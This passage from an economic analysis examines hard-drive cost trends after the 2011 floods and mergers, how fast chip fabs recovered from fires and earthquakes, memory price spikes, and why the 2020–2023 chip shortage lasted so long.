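The other main possible cause of the slower fall in storage costs is the mergers of 2011 and 2012, which cut the number of drive makers from five to three. Regulators let Western Digital buy Hitachi's drive business on the condition that it sell some of Hitachi's production lines to Toshiba.

Higher profit margins alone cannot explain a slowdown that lasted a decade. 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026) reports that typical operating margins rose from 6–7% to 11–16% after the floods and mergers. If costs stayed the same, that would raise prices by 4–12%, but only once. The mergers could have kept the Kryder rate low year after year only by slowing innovation.

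In economic theory, having fewer rivals can either slow innovation or speed it up. Makers have less need to improve their products, but they can also avoid duplicating research and have more profit to spend on it. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) models the drive industry from 1996 to 2015, when the number of makers fell from about a dozen to three. In the model, a firm can invest in better production, propose a merger, leave the market or carry on as before.

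They first estimated how demand responds to price. Then they inferred each firm's production costs from its market share, since in their model firms with lower costs sell more. Finally, they worked out what investing and merging cost from how often firms did each. For example, if firms often merged for a small gain in profit, merging must have been cheap.

The incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Beyond three it may rise, level off or fall, depending on the firm and the period. This suggests that going from five makers to three may not have done much harm, but that a further merger probably would. The draft recommended blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remained, which would have stopped the 2011 deals. The final version, Igami and Uetake (2020), finds that a threshold of three is about right, which would have allowed them.

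However, the model cannot show whether the mergers slowed the fall in storage costs, because it takes Kryder's Law as given. In the model, a firm innovates when it improves relative to the industry's common trend.

Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation*, tested the effect more directly. They used quarterly data from 2007 to 2016 on research spending as a share of revenue, patents, the number of new drives on Amazon and the price per gigabyte of those drives. The product data cover 1,931 hard drives and 1,353 solid-state drives. They compared the hard-drive makers with makers of flash storage to estimate what would have happened without the mergers.

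Seagate's innovation increased on all four measures. Western Digital spent a larger share of its revenue on research but had mixed results, and its spending became less effective at lowering the price per gigabyte. This may be because China's competition authority made it run Hitachi's business separately from its own. The estimates for Toshiba are unreliable, partly because storage was only about a quarter of its business.

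Bennato and colleagues do not claim that the mergers caused these changes. The floods are another reason for caution. They hit the drive makers but not the flash makers while the mergers were closing, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the floods from those of the mergers. The price data are also weak, because the study used May 2017 prices even for drives launched years earlier. Still, research spending rose relative to revenue at all three makers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped trying to innovate.

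### A delay or a lasting change of slope?

After a temporary delay, prices go back to falling at the old rate. They stay a fixed number of years behind the old trend, unless they fall faster for a while and narrow the gap. After a lasting slowdown in the decline, the gap widens every year, even when the factories are running normally.

Backblaze bought drives throughout the period. The table compares the prices it paid with a 30% yearly fall from 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011, calculated using Gwern's formula. The last price comes from Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

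| Date | Price per gigabyte | Years behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 4.4 cents | 2.0 |
| January 2017 | about 3 cents | 4.3 |
| November 2022 | 1.44 cents | 8.0 |

Six of the eight years of setback accumulated after September 2013, long after drive output had recovered. The price was falling more slowly, by about 11.5% a year from then until November 2022. Gwern's own prices show the same pattern over a shorter period. The setback in them grew from two years in March 2012 to about three and a quarter in August 2014.

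Rosenthal's forecast held up well by comparison. In 2014 he predicted a Kryder rate of 10–20% a year, and a later check against Backblaze's prices for 2013 to 2017 found that the actual rate was within that range. Backblaze reported a fall of just over 9% a year for 2017 to 2022, but it apparently divided the total fall by the number of years. The compound rate was higher, at 13–16% a year.

Prices alone don't show the cause, because they also reflect scarcity and profit margins. Density is a better measure of the technology, because a shortage of drives doesn't change how many bits fit on a disk. Density grew by about 39% a year in the 2000s, according to the National Academies. Growth slowed to about 11% a year around 2010, according to Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, which draws on IBM data.

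If a disk costs the same to make, density growth of 39% a year cuts the cost per gigabyte by 28% a year, while growth of 11% cuts it by only 10%. The yearly fall in Backblaze's cost per gigabyte slowed from about 30% to 11.5%, so slower density growth could account for nearly all of the change.

Other sources of savings had also weakened. Rosenthal (2012), in *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB*, attributes about three-quarters of the earlier fall in cost to density and suggests that the rest came from larger production volumes, better manufacturing and shrinking margins. All three trends had reversed by 2012. Volumes kept falling, from 652 million drives in 2010 to 122 million in 2023 (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024).

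The floods do not seem to have slowed density growth as well, though a trend that changed "around 2010" could perhaps have changed in late 2011. HAMR had missed its planned 2009 launch well before the floods, and the floods did not make the technology any harder to build.

It is less clear whether the floods also raised prices permanently by a smaller amount. A steady fall of 9.5% a year from September 2011 would have led to the actual price in November 2022, so if that was the underlying rate, the market had fully made up for the floods by then. If the underlying rate was 11.5%, drives still cost 28% more than they would have at that rate, though the mergers may account for part of the difference. In either case, the floods delayed the fall in prices by at most two years at the new, slower pace.

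### Rising prices in 2026

In 2022 Backblaze expected shops to sell drives for 1 cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. Contract prices for hard drives began to rise around mid-2025, and by June 2026 they had gone up for five quarters in a row (TechNews 科技新報, *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大*, 2026). Makers were supplying data centers first, which left too few drives for other buyers. *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price.

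The average increase was much smaller. 虎嗅网 reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the price per gigabyte was 14% higher than a year earlier, while makers shipped 29% more capacity. This is a demand shock, because the quantity sold is growing. It fell in 2011, although Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, has compared the current supply problems to that year, according to Semafor's *Seagate CEO sees ‘no limit’ to storage technology as streaming, AI beckon*.

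For buyers without contracts, much of the fall in storage costs since the floods may have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30-terabyte solid-state drive. If the ratio in the title is per gigabyte, hard drives cost about 4 cents per gigabyte, close to what Backblaze paid in September 2011. Backblaze buys in bulk, though, so the comparison probably overstates the reversal.

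Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) helped cut Seagate's cost per terabyte by about 15% in its 2026 fiscal year, while its price per terabyte rose by about 1%. The cost fell faster than Backblaze's prices did in the decade after the floods, but Seagate kept the savings as profit, and its gross margin rose to 46%.

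## How soon does a damaged chip factory recover, and what do prices do meanwhile?

Damaged chip fabs have taken from three days to more than six months to return to full output. Stoppages were shortest when engineers only had to check the machines and throw away spoiled wafers, and longest when a clean room had collapsed. Prices have matched the severity of the damage much less closely than recovery times have. Memory prices more than doubled in 1993 after an explosion that damaged no memory fab, but barely moved after the 2024 Taiwan earthquake, which stopped production at two memory makers.

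### The Naka fire of March 2021

Renesas, a Japanese company, is a leading maker of microcontrollers, the small chips that control fuel injection and dozens of other functions in a car. On March 19, 2021, an electrical fault set fire to a plating machine in the N3 building of its Naka factory. The fire burned about 600 of the 12,000 square meters of clean room on the first floor, or 5%, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021). The building remained sound, but the fire damaged the air conditioning and the pure water supply.

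Renesas first counted 11 burned machines, about 2% of the building's equipment. By March 30, engineers had found damage to another 12, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). The 23 machines were only about 4% of the total, but the whole line had stopped because smoke had spread through the clean room and wafers couldn't skip the steps that the burned machines performed.

Renesas reported its progress in a series of notices, from *UPDATE 5* (2021) on the clean room to *UPDATE 10* (2021) on the return to full production.

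| Date in 2021 | Days after the fire | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | 21 | Clean room running again |
| April 17 | 29 | Production restarts at just under 10% of capacity |
| May 31 | 73 | 88% of capacity |
| June 24 | 97 | 100% of capacity |
| Third week of July | about 120 | Shipments expected to reach their old level |

Renesas lost less than the full 97 days of production because the line ran at part capacity for most of that time. If output rose steadily between these dates and met the company's target of 50% at the end of April, the loss was equivalent to about 49 days of production.

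Equipment makers, materials suppliers, construction firms and other partners sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help. They cleaned the floors, walls and the space above the ceiling, and replaced the air filters. Toyota and Nissan also sent workers, Taipei Times (2021) reported. Two-thirds of the line's chips went to the car industry, and the wider chip shortage had already forced some carmakers to cut production.

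Replacing the machines took longer than cleaning. Japan's economy ministry asked equipment makers to put Renesas' orders first. It could not compel them, according to Kelly's *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*, so officials telephoned and emailed companies in Japan and abroad. At the end of March, Renesas expected to obtain 11 of the 23 machines in April. It got 17, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021), and could temporarily manage without another four because the new machines processed more wafers than the old ones.

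It is hard to say how much the ministry's calls contributed, since equipment makers had their own reasons to help a regular customer. Renesas had warned that some replacements could take several months, so getting 17 machines within six weeks was fast. The last machine, a polisher, arrived on May 27 and needed until about mid-June to start up, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). That delivery largely explains why the line reached full capacity more than three weeks after its end-of-May target.

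### Why shipments lagged behind production

Customers receive nothing new from a restarted line until its first wafers are finished, which took about two months at Naka in 2011. At that pace, wafers that entered the line in mid-May 2021, when it was still well below full capacity, would have shipped in mid-July.

Part-finished wafers and finished chips in stock can fill part of the gap in deliveries. About three-quarters of the part-finished wafers in N3 survived the fire, so Renesas could ship those before any new ones. It expected shipments to begin about 60 days after the fire for wafers on the first floor and 90 days for those on the second. The finished chips helped much less. They were worth about ¥2 billion, less than five days of the line's normal sales of about ¥13 billion a month.

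Another Renesas factory or an outside foundry could in principle make about two-thirds of N3's products, and Evertiq reported that Renesas planned to use its plant in Ehime, in western Japan. At first Renesas warned that strong demand had left too little free capacity to move all of these products immediately. A month after the fire, it expected to replace 98% of two months' lost output for the products that outside foundries could make, up from just over 90% in its March estimate.

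The other third of N3's products had no substitute fab. The average across all products matters little to a carmaker, because one missing microcontroller can hold up a car.

### The same factory after the 2011 earthquake

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 11, 2011, did far more damage at Naka than the fire ten years later. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) describes collapsed walls and ceilings and hundreds of wholly or partly destroyed machines. People could walk into the clean rooms in street shoes. Ten days after the earthquake, Renesas expected to need six months just to restart mass production.

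The Renesas factory restarted in less than three months. Its 200-millimeter wafer line resumed on June 1 and its 300-millimeter line on June 6, according to Renesas (2011). Matsuo, a former adviser to the company, credits the help from outside workers. At the peak, more than 2,500 of them worked there each day, around the clock, and some came from competitors. Dan Mahoney, who ran Renesas' American subsidiary, told The Detroit Bureau that the competitors helped partly out of self-interest. A typical car contains chips from several makers, so the other chipmakers also lost sales while Renesas could not deliver.

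Full recovery took much longer than the restart. In September the factory reached 90% of its original capacity, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011). Renesas expected total supply, including chips from other factories, to return to its old level at the end of that month, more than 200 days after the earthquake.

In June the other factories supplied only about 10% of Naka's former capacity, and Renesas did not expect the share to reach 50% until October, when Naka itself would be nearly repaired. Matsuo gives two reasons for the slow start that would also apply to accelerators. Renesas had inherited its fabs from Hitachi, Mitsubishi and NEC, and each group had its own methods, so even fabs with similar equipment could not easily make each other's chips. Customers also certified individual production lines, and Renesas could not easily change the equipment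 or the process afterwards. When the company needed an outside foundry, it chose GlobalFoundries, which had taken over an old Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers knew.

Toyota bought its electronic control systems from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, but all of them bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. In April, Toyota's production in Japan was 78% lower than a year earlier, and in May it was still 54% lower. Naka was only one cause, because many other parts were also missing. Still, Matsuo suggests that dependence on Naka may explain why Toyota needed three months to recover and Honda four, while Nissan needed two.

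After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas reinforced the factory and set a target of restarting within one month of a similar earthquake. In 2021 it restarted 29 days after the fire, but the damage was much smaller than in 2011, so this is little evidence that Renesas could meet the target.

### TSMC after the earthquakes of 1999 and 2024

The earthquake of September 21, 1999, killed thousands of people in Taiwan but left TSMC's clean rooms intact. The main obstacle to restarting was a lack of electricity. The company had only a quarter of its usual supply on the third day, and full power returned on the fifth, according to Semiconductor Digest. TSMC's president had warned that the disruption would last much longer if power stayed limited.

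Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Semiconductor Digest reports that wafer production was at 90% of normal on the eighth day. But a week after the earthquake, TSMC (1999) announced that 90% of its *equipment* was ready and that it expected production to reach only 80% by the end of the month. TSMC's *Third Quarter Results for the Period Ended September 30, 1999* (1999) reports production above 90% after ten days, with all equipment ready by October 22. Ten days is therefore a safer estimate of the time production took to return to near normal.

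TSMC threw away about 23,000 wafers, or 5% of a quarter's capacity. It estimated that it lost a total of NT$2.8 billion in sales, about 13 days' worth at that quarter's rate. The company reported record shipments for the quarter, but this is weak evidence of resilience, because the earthquake came only nine days before the quarter ended.

TSMC recovered even faster from a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024. More than 70% of its equipment was running within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The fabs kept their power, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines were not damaged. TSMC lost about NT$3 billion after insurance, mainly from spoiled wafers and materials. Earthquakes in January 2025 cost another NT$5.3 billion, according to TSMC.

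TSMC expected to make up most of its lost April 2024 production by the end of June. A fab can catch up that quickly only if it has spare capacity. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines now have little, so a similar loss there would probably take longer to make up.

### What fast repair depended on

Toshiba (2025) published the recovery times of three of its fabs after earthquakes and explained the causes of the delays in unusual detail. The table combines them with the cases above and with an earlier earthquake at Naka, described in Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*.

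| Fab and event | Main damage or obstacle | Return to normal production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, April 2024 earthquake | Spoiled wafers | 3 days |
| Renesas Naka, February 2021 earthquake | Shutdown for inspection | 8 days |
| TSMC, September 1999 earthquake | Loss of power, spoiled wafers | Over 90% after 10 days |
| Toshiba Kaga, January 2024 earthquake | Exhaust ducts, quartz parts | 35 days |
| Toshiba Oita, January 2022 earthquake | Quartz parts | 36 days |
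| Toshiba Iwate, March 2011 earthquake | Ceilings, walls, ducts, machines | 80 days |
| Renesas Naka, March 2021 fire | Smoke, 23 machines | 97 days |
| Renesas Naka, March 2011 earthquake | Ceilings, walls, hundreds of machines | 90% after about six months |

The building still stood in every case. Mahoney called this the "key break" in 2011, because repairs inside could begin at once. The table therefore doesn't cover a fab that has to be rebuilt, which would take years. Toshiba's 80 days also exclude a damaged older production line at Iwate that the company abandoned.

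When the building was structurally sound, recovery time depended on how quickly a factory could get a few scarce parts. At Oita, Toshiba restored power, water and other services within a day and most of the machines within two weeks, but took 36 days to reach normal output because it had to wait for replacement quartz parts for the furnaces that heat wafers. By 2024, it had built up stocks of these parts and a shared database of what each factory held. When an earthquake struck Kaga on New Year's Day that year, the parts arrived much sooner, but cracked exhaust ducts caused a new delay. Repairs to the manufacturing equipment could not begin for 21 days, partly because workers were on holiday.

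Losing a fab's own staff would delay repairs far more than a holiday did. Outside workers can clean a clean room or repair ducts, but someone who knows the production line has to tell them what to restore first. In all of these cases the experienced engineers were still available, and at Kaga more came from Toshiba's undamaged factories.

Equipment makers also had to be able to deliver, and in 2021 they did, despite booming demand for chips. But Renesas needed only 23 machines. Equipment makers can prioritize an order that small without much trouble. Because priority for one company makes others wait, it would help much less if many fabs needed thousands of machines at once.

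Toshiba notes that help from other companies worked well in 2022 because the damage was limited. Thousands of people helped at Naka in 2011, so a regional disaster does not always prevent such help, but most of Japan's industry lay outside the worst-hit area. If many fabs were destroyed at once, the undamaged ones could spare fewer engineers and parts for each destroyed fab.

### Why memory prices can rise by more than the loss

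If memory makers fill their contracts first, the whole shortfall lands on spot buyers, many of them small companies:

spot shortfall = s / m

Here *s* is the share of total supply that is missing and *m* is the share normally sold on the spot market. If an accident removes 5% of the supply and a fifth of all memory is normally sold on the spot market, spot buyers lose 25% of their supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price formula from the first section gives a rise of 78%. If the same loss were spread evenly over all buyers, the price would rise by only 11%.

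Panic buying adds to this. If buyers who normally keep four weeks of chips in stock build that up to six weeks over the next month, their orders for the month rise by almost half, even though they use no more chips than before. Memory is easy to store and resell, so traders can stock up too. All of this can happen before there is a shortage, because people buy when they expect one.

On July 4, 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped production of an epoxy resin used in packaging memory chips. According to press reports collected by Gwern, the average spot price of DRAM rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, with individual quotes ranging from $69 to $119. The average price large companies paid rose less, by about half, from $37 in May to $55. One analyst expected the higher prices to add about $30 to the cost of a computer from a large maker and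 $100 to $150 to one from a small maker.

A report from the time put the plant's share of the world's resin supply at 60%. Jim Handy, a memory-market analyst, later put the loss at over 90%, but only for the epoxy that attached memory chips to their packages. The figures may both be right if the plant had a larger share of that grade. The lower one is safer to use because it dates from the time of the accident. Both figures describe the supply of resin rather than of memory chips. The explosion damaged no DRAM fab, and the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week.

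The plant took more than four months to repair, and the DRAM shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Gwern points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 as a possible lasting effect of the explosion, but admits that the explosion's real impact is hard to see. Handy gives a more convincing account, in which a shortage was already developing in 1993, the explosion brought it on suddenly, and other causes kept it going.

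Handy was drawing a comparison with a fire at SK Hynix's DRAM factory in Wuxi, China, in 2013, when the extent of the damage was still unknown. Buyers often have to decide whether to stock up before they know how bad the damage is. Even Renesas took 11 days to find that the Naka fire had affected twice as many machines as the company first thought.

### The 1999 price spike

Much of the jump in memory prices in September 1999 came before the Taiwan earthquake that many buyers blamed for it. Four days before the earthquake, *Shortage of chips could add 10% to PC prices* (Arthur, 1999) reported that memory prices had quadrupled since July and that spot prices had doubled in the past week.

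The earthquake then set off a rush. One Californian dealer told CRN's *Taiwan In Turmoil* that a 64-megabyte memory module cost $144 that day and would cost $167 the next. The spot price of a DRAM chip passed $20 on September 23, according to Tech Monitor. In the first week of October it was still close to $20 after falling about 20% from its peak, according to The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999). That implies a peak of about $25.

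By the end of October the price had fallen to around $10. An analyst quoted by Tech Monitor explained that Japanese and Korean memory makers had expected Taiwan's fabs to take longer to recover. Buyers had also stockpiled more memory than they needed during the panic, so they cut their orders. The spike lasted about a month, and buyers at the peak paid two and a half times the later price.

### When a brief power failure destroys weeks of output

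Two power failures at Toshiba's factories for NAND flash, the type of memory that keeps its data without power, were brief but caused large physical losses, the opposite pattern to the Sumitomo explosion. On December 8, 2010, the voltage at one fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab was fully operating again two days later, but Gwern cites estimates that the dip cut its output for the quarter by 20% and world output by 7.5%.

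Two days are only about 2% of a quarter, so the stoppage alone can't account for a 20% loss. Spoiled wafers are the likely explanation, because a fab contains weeks of part-finished work and a sudden loss of power can ruin wafers at many steps at once. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut at a factory that Toshiba shared with Western Digital reduced the world's NAND flash output for that quarter by about 16%, so the length of a stoppage is a poor measure of how much supply is lost.

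| Event | Loss | Price | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo explosion, July 1993 | 60% of the supply of a resin, but no memory fab | Spot DRAM rose 2.3-fold in four weeks | Substitutes within a week; plant after more than four months |
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | 5% of a quarter's wafer capacity at TSMC | Spot DRAM peaked at about $25 a chip, then fell to about $10 | TSMC above 90% after ten days; price back down within about five weeks |
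| Toshiba voltage dip, December 2010 | 7.5% of a quarter's world NAND flash output | – | Fab running fully after two days |
| Toshiba power cut, June 2019 | About 16% of a quarter's world NAND flash output | – | – |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | At most about 1% of a quarter's world DRAM output | Very small rise | TSMC fully running after three days |

The table can't be used to estimate the elasticity of demand for memory chips. The 1993 spot price rose without any measured loss of memory chips. The 1999 price was already climbing steeply before the earthquake, and the 1999 loss is for TSMC, which mostly made chips other than memory.

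### Why the 2024 earthquake did not raise prices much

After the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, the big memory makers stopped quoting prices, as if prices might spike. Micron, which made most of its DRAM in Taiwan, paused until it had assessed the damage. Samsung and SK Hynix also paused, although neither made any DRAM there. Yet spot prices hardly rose, according to I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines Following Major Earthquake* (2024), because demand had been weak for weeks and supply was ample. The loss was also small, at 1% or less of the quarter's output, according to I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*.

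The 2024 case thus differed from those of 1993 and 1999 in both the size of the loss and the state of the market, and we can't tell from it alone which mattered more. The 1993 case suggests that the market did, since prices doubled then even though no memory fab was lost.

Disasters have had little effect on average prices across the chip industry. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* compared monthly price changes after several disasters with the five-year average for the same month. In the month of a disaster, chip prices rose 2.2% more than usual on average, and the largest difference was 11%, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. These averages can hide a spike in one product, but they are closer than spot quotes to what a typical buyer pays.

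The DRAM market of late 2026 looks more like those of 1993 and 1999 than that of 2024, because prices are already rising. Long-term agreements with capped prices cover about half of purchases. If makers filled those agreements in full, an accident that removed 5% of the supply would leave other buyers with 10% less. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, that loss would raise the uncapped price by about 23%, before any panic buying.

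## Why did the chip shortage that began in 2020 last so long?

The Renesas fab at Naka returned to full output 97 days after its fire, but the wider chip shortage lasted more than two years. It began in late 2020 and eased in 2022 for makers of phones and computers and in 2023 for most carmakers. Demand had modestly outgrown capacity, buyers had little stock to fall back on, and many ordered more than they needed. No disaster had destroyed much of the world's chipmaking capacity. The shortage ended mainly because demand weakened, before most of the new fabs had opened.

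### How carmakers lost their place in the queue

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed car factories, and carmakers cancelled chip orders. World car production fell by 16% that year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). People who had to work and study at home were buying computers and phones, as Altium's *The Great Automotive Chip Shortage of 2021* (2021) describes, and foundries reassigned the carmakers' unused capacity to the companies that made these products. From the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, fabs ran at more than 90% of capacity, which is very high for machines that need regular maintenance.

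That figure comes from the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), which also reports a survey of more than 150 chip producers and buyers. The department sent out its questions in September 2021 and published the results in January 2022.

Car sales recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers began ordering chips again in late 2020. Delivery normally took three to four months, but the foundries had no free capacity, so the wait grew to a year or more.

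Few carmakers could raise this with a foundry directly. A carmaker typically bought electronic control units from a parts supplier. The supplier bought the chips from a company such as Renesas or NXP, which often hired a foundry to make them. The Commerce Department found that chip producers did not always have a clear sense of demand, and that buyers did not always know where their chips came from.

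In 2021, disruptions such as the Naka fire, winter storms and pandemic shutdowns at chip plants reduced supply, but fabs as a whole still made more chips than before the pandemic. By the test in the first section, the shortage was therefore mainly a demand shock. For carmakers it was more like a supply shock, because they received fewer chips than they had planned for.

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the chip shortage reduced vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021, about 11% of 2019 output. The loss was largest in the third quarter, at 3.5 million. The shortage reduced production by another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. These figures compare carmakers' announcements with their earlier production plans, so they depend on how realistic the plans were. The US Department of Commerce put the 2021 loss lower, at nearly 8 million.

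### How a modest gap became a long wait

In the Commerce survey, median demand for the chips that buyers named was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the chips that were hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply to less than 5. The fall was presumably smaller for chips that were easy to get.

Buyers hid the shortage at first by drawing down their stocks. If supply is 10% below use, 35 days of stock can cover the gap for 350 days. But buyers later wanted to rebuild their stocks. If output then rises to 5% above use, replacing those 35 days of stock takes 700 days, or nearly two years. Low stocks also made buyers vulnerable to accidents. The department warned that a shutdown of two or three weeks at a chip plant abroad could halt an American factory that held only three to five days of chips.

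Buyers made the wait longer by trying to protect themselves. Suppose buyers use 100 chips a week, hold four weeks of stock and order 13 weeks ahead, so they have 1,300 chips on order. The fabs can make at most 100 chips a week. Then an accident stops production for four weeks.

1. Buyers use up their stock of 400 chips and keep ordering 100 a week. When production restarts, they have 1,700 chips on order, and a new order takes 17 weeks.
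2. They order another 400 chips to rebuild their stocks. The fabs can't work any faster, so the wait rises to 21 weeks.
3. A buyer looking 21 weeks ahead now sees deliveries that only match its use, with nothing left over for stock. Buyers order 400 more, and the wait reaches 25 weeks.
4. Some buyers place the same order with a second supplier as well. If they duplicate half of the 2,500 chips on order, the total rises to 3,750 and the wait to more than 37 weeks.

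The fabs lost only four weeks of output, and nobody used more than 100 chips a week, but the wait almost tripled. It would shrink just as suddenly if buyers cancelled their duplicate orders.

A product that uses many different chips is especially exposed to shortages. Nio, a Chinese maker of electric cars, needs more than 1,000 different chips to keep production running. If each of 1,000 chips had a 99.9% chance of being in stock, and shortages of different chips were unrelated, Nio would have all of them only 37% of the time.

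Average lead times roughly doubled. The figures below come from the research firm Susquehanna, as reported by TechSpot, fDi Intelligence, Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) and SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023).

| Date | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 12.7 weeks |
| May 2020 | 13.6 weeks |
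| May 2022 | 27.1 weeks |
| August 2022 | 26.8 weeks |
| October 2022 | 25.5 weeks |
| December 2022 | about 24 weeks |

Other data show longer waits. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* (2023) reports an average wait of 27 weeks in January 2023, down from a peak of 36 weeks a year earlier. Waits were longest for car chips. In June 2022, Reuters checked 100 car chips from five large makers and found waits that ranged from 6 to 198 weeks and averaged about a year, according to BusinessLIVE (2022).

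Nobody seems to have measured how many orders were duplicates. The timing fits the example, though, because the lead times Susquehanna tracked peaked in May 2022, well after the worst losses of car production. Its analyst Chris Rolland still saw over-ordering that September. In March 2023, SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reported that distributors were reluctant to quote shorter waits because they feared customers would cancel orders. Published lead times therefore probably overstated the shortage, especially near its end.

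### Why brokers' prices multiplied while the official index barely moved

Chip prices rose by anywhere from a few percent to twentyfold during the shortage, depending on who was buying. The table combines official data from YCharts' *US Producer Price Index* (2026) with reports from SiliconANGLE's *TSMC will reportedly raise prices of advanced chips by 10%* (2021), TechHQ's *Chip delivery time shrank by four days, the most in years*, Fierce Electronics and BusinessLIVE.

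| Price | Increase |
|---|---|
| US producer price index for chips, October 2021 to February 2023 | 7% |
| TSMC's prices, announced in August 2021 | about 10% for advanced chips, 20% for older ones |
| Chip suppliers' own prices | 10–20% on average |
| Prices seen by an online components seller, over one year | 30% on average |
| Brokers' prices | 10 to 20 times normal |

*TSMC Hikes Chip Prices by up to 20% as Shortage Persists* (Nikkei Asia, 2021) describes the increase as the steepest single rise in TSMC's history, but it was small compared with what desperate buyers were paying elsewhere.

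Long-term contracts probably prolonged the shortage by keeping chip prices from rising. In the year to September 2021, US prices for intermediate goods, which are used to make other products, rose by more than 21%, while prices for chips and other electronic components stayed fairly stable. *Semiconductor bottlenecks and prices* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, suggests that long-term agreements between chip suppliers and their customers held prices down, so suppliers rationed chips instead of selling them to the highest bidder. The post says this possibility needs more research, but the long lead times support it. Buyers would not have had to wait a year if prices had risen enough to balance supply and demand.

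The index also leaves out most of the extreme prices, because it tracks what US producers charge, not what brokers in Shenzhen charge for resold chips. Even an average of all chip prices would hide much of the problem. If brokers sold 1% of all chips at 15 times the usual price and the rest sold at the usual price, the average would rise by only 14%. Still, a 7% increase was unusual for this index, which had fallen by 70% since 1998.

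Small companies depended most on brokers. Asia Business Daily's *Profiteering on Open Markets During Shortages* reports that in South Korea, large companies could negotiate with chipmakers, but small ones buying a few hundred chips at a time had to go through agencies. The brokers' chips were sometimes recycled, mislabeled or damaged by poor storage.

Brokers' asking prices can also overstate what buyers will pay. BusinessLIVE describes Kelvin Pang, a trader in Singapore who held 62,000 microcontrollers that had cost their original buyer $23.80 each. He was asking $375 each, nearly 16 times as much, but the offers he had turned down were for $100, about four times the original price.

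The price formula from the first section can be used to estimate how little buyers responded to price. In mid-2022, a TrendForce analyst estimated that car suppliers were getting about 80 of every 100 power-management chips they needed. At 10 to 20 times the normal price, that 20% shortfall implies an elasticity of demand of 0.07 to 0.10, much lower than the 0.3 to 0.6 implied by spot prices for hard drives after the Thai floods. At four times the normal price, it would be 0.16. These elasticities are rough because they are based on spot prices that were not specific to power-management chips.

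### Why old, cheap chips were hardest to get

The Commerce survey found the worst shortages in microcontrollers, analog chips (used to manage power and radio signals, for example) and optoelectronic chips (used in sensors and switches). Fabs made many of these chips with processes of 40 to 250 nanometers, and some analog chips with an 800-nanometer process. The most advanced fabs already used a 5-nanometer process.

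Carmakers had good reason to pay far more than usual for these parts. A car contained about $500 worth of chips in 2020. The Commerce Department cited an estimate that the industry had lost $210 billion in revenue on nearly 8 million cars that weren't built, or about $26,000 per car. Doubling the price of every chip would have added only about $500 to the cost of a car, far less than the revenue lost by not building it.

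But high prices did not bring much new capacity, because chipmakers expected prices to fall again. Digitimes reported that TSMC planned to raise its price for a 28-nanometer wafer to nearly $3,000 from January 2022. If a new fab for such wafers cost $5 billion and made 40,000 a month, the building and machines alone would cost about $2,080 per wafer over five years. An older fab whose machines are already paid off doesn't have this cost, so it can undercut the new one as soon as the shortage ends.

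Companies therefore put most of their investment into advanced processes. The analyst Andrew Lu, quoted in ETCentric's *TSMC to Raise Its Chip Prices as Global Shortage Continues*, thought TSMC had spent too much on its most advanced chips and was raising prices to make up for it. In mid-2023, when the shortage was mostly over, S&P Global Mobility still saw a structural lack of capacity for older processes.

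Chipmakers that did want to expand had trouble getting the machines they needed. Equipment for making older kinds of chips had been scarce even before 2020. By August 2021, the equipment makers were themselves short of chips, according to IHS Markit.

Carmakers also couldn't simply buy chips meant for phones, because car chips have to meet different standards and a replacement has to pass new tests, which can take months. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, moved some capacity to car chips in 2022, but only after its other customers started buying less.

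Unlike these chips, AI accelerators are profitable enough to pay for new fabs. But AI servers also contain cheap power chips, and a server can't work without them, just as a car can't work without its microcontrollers.

### What carmakers did instead

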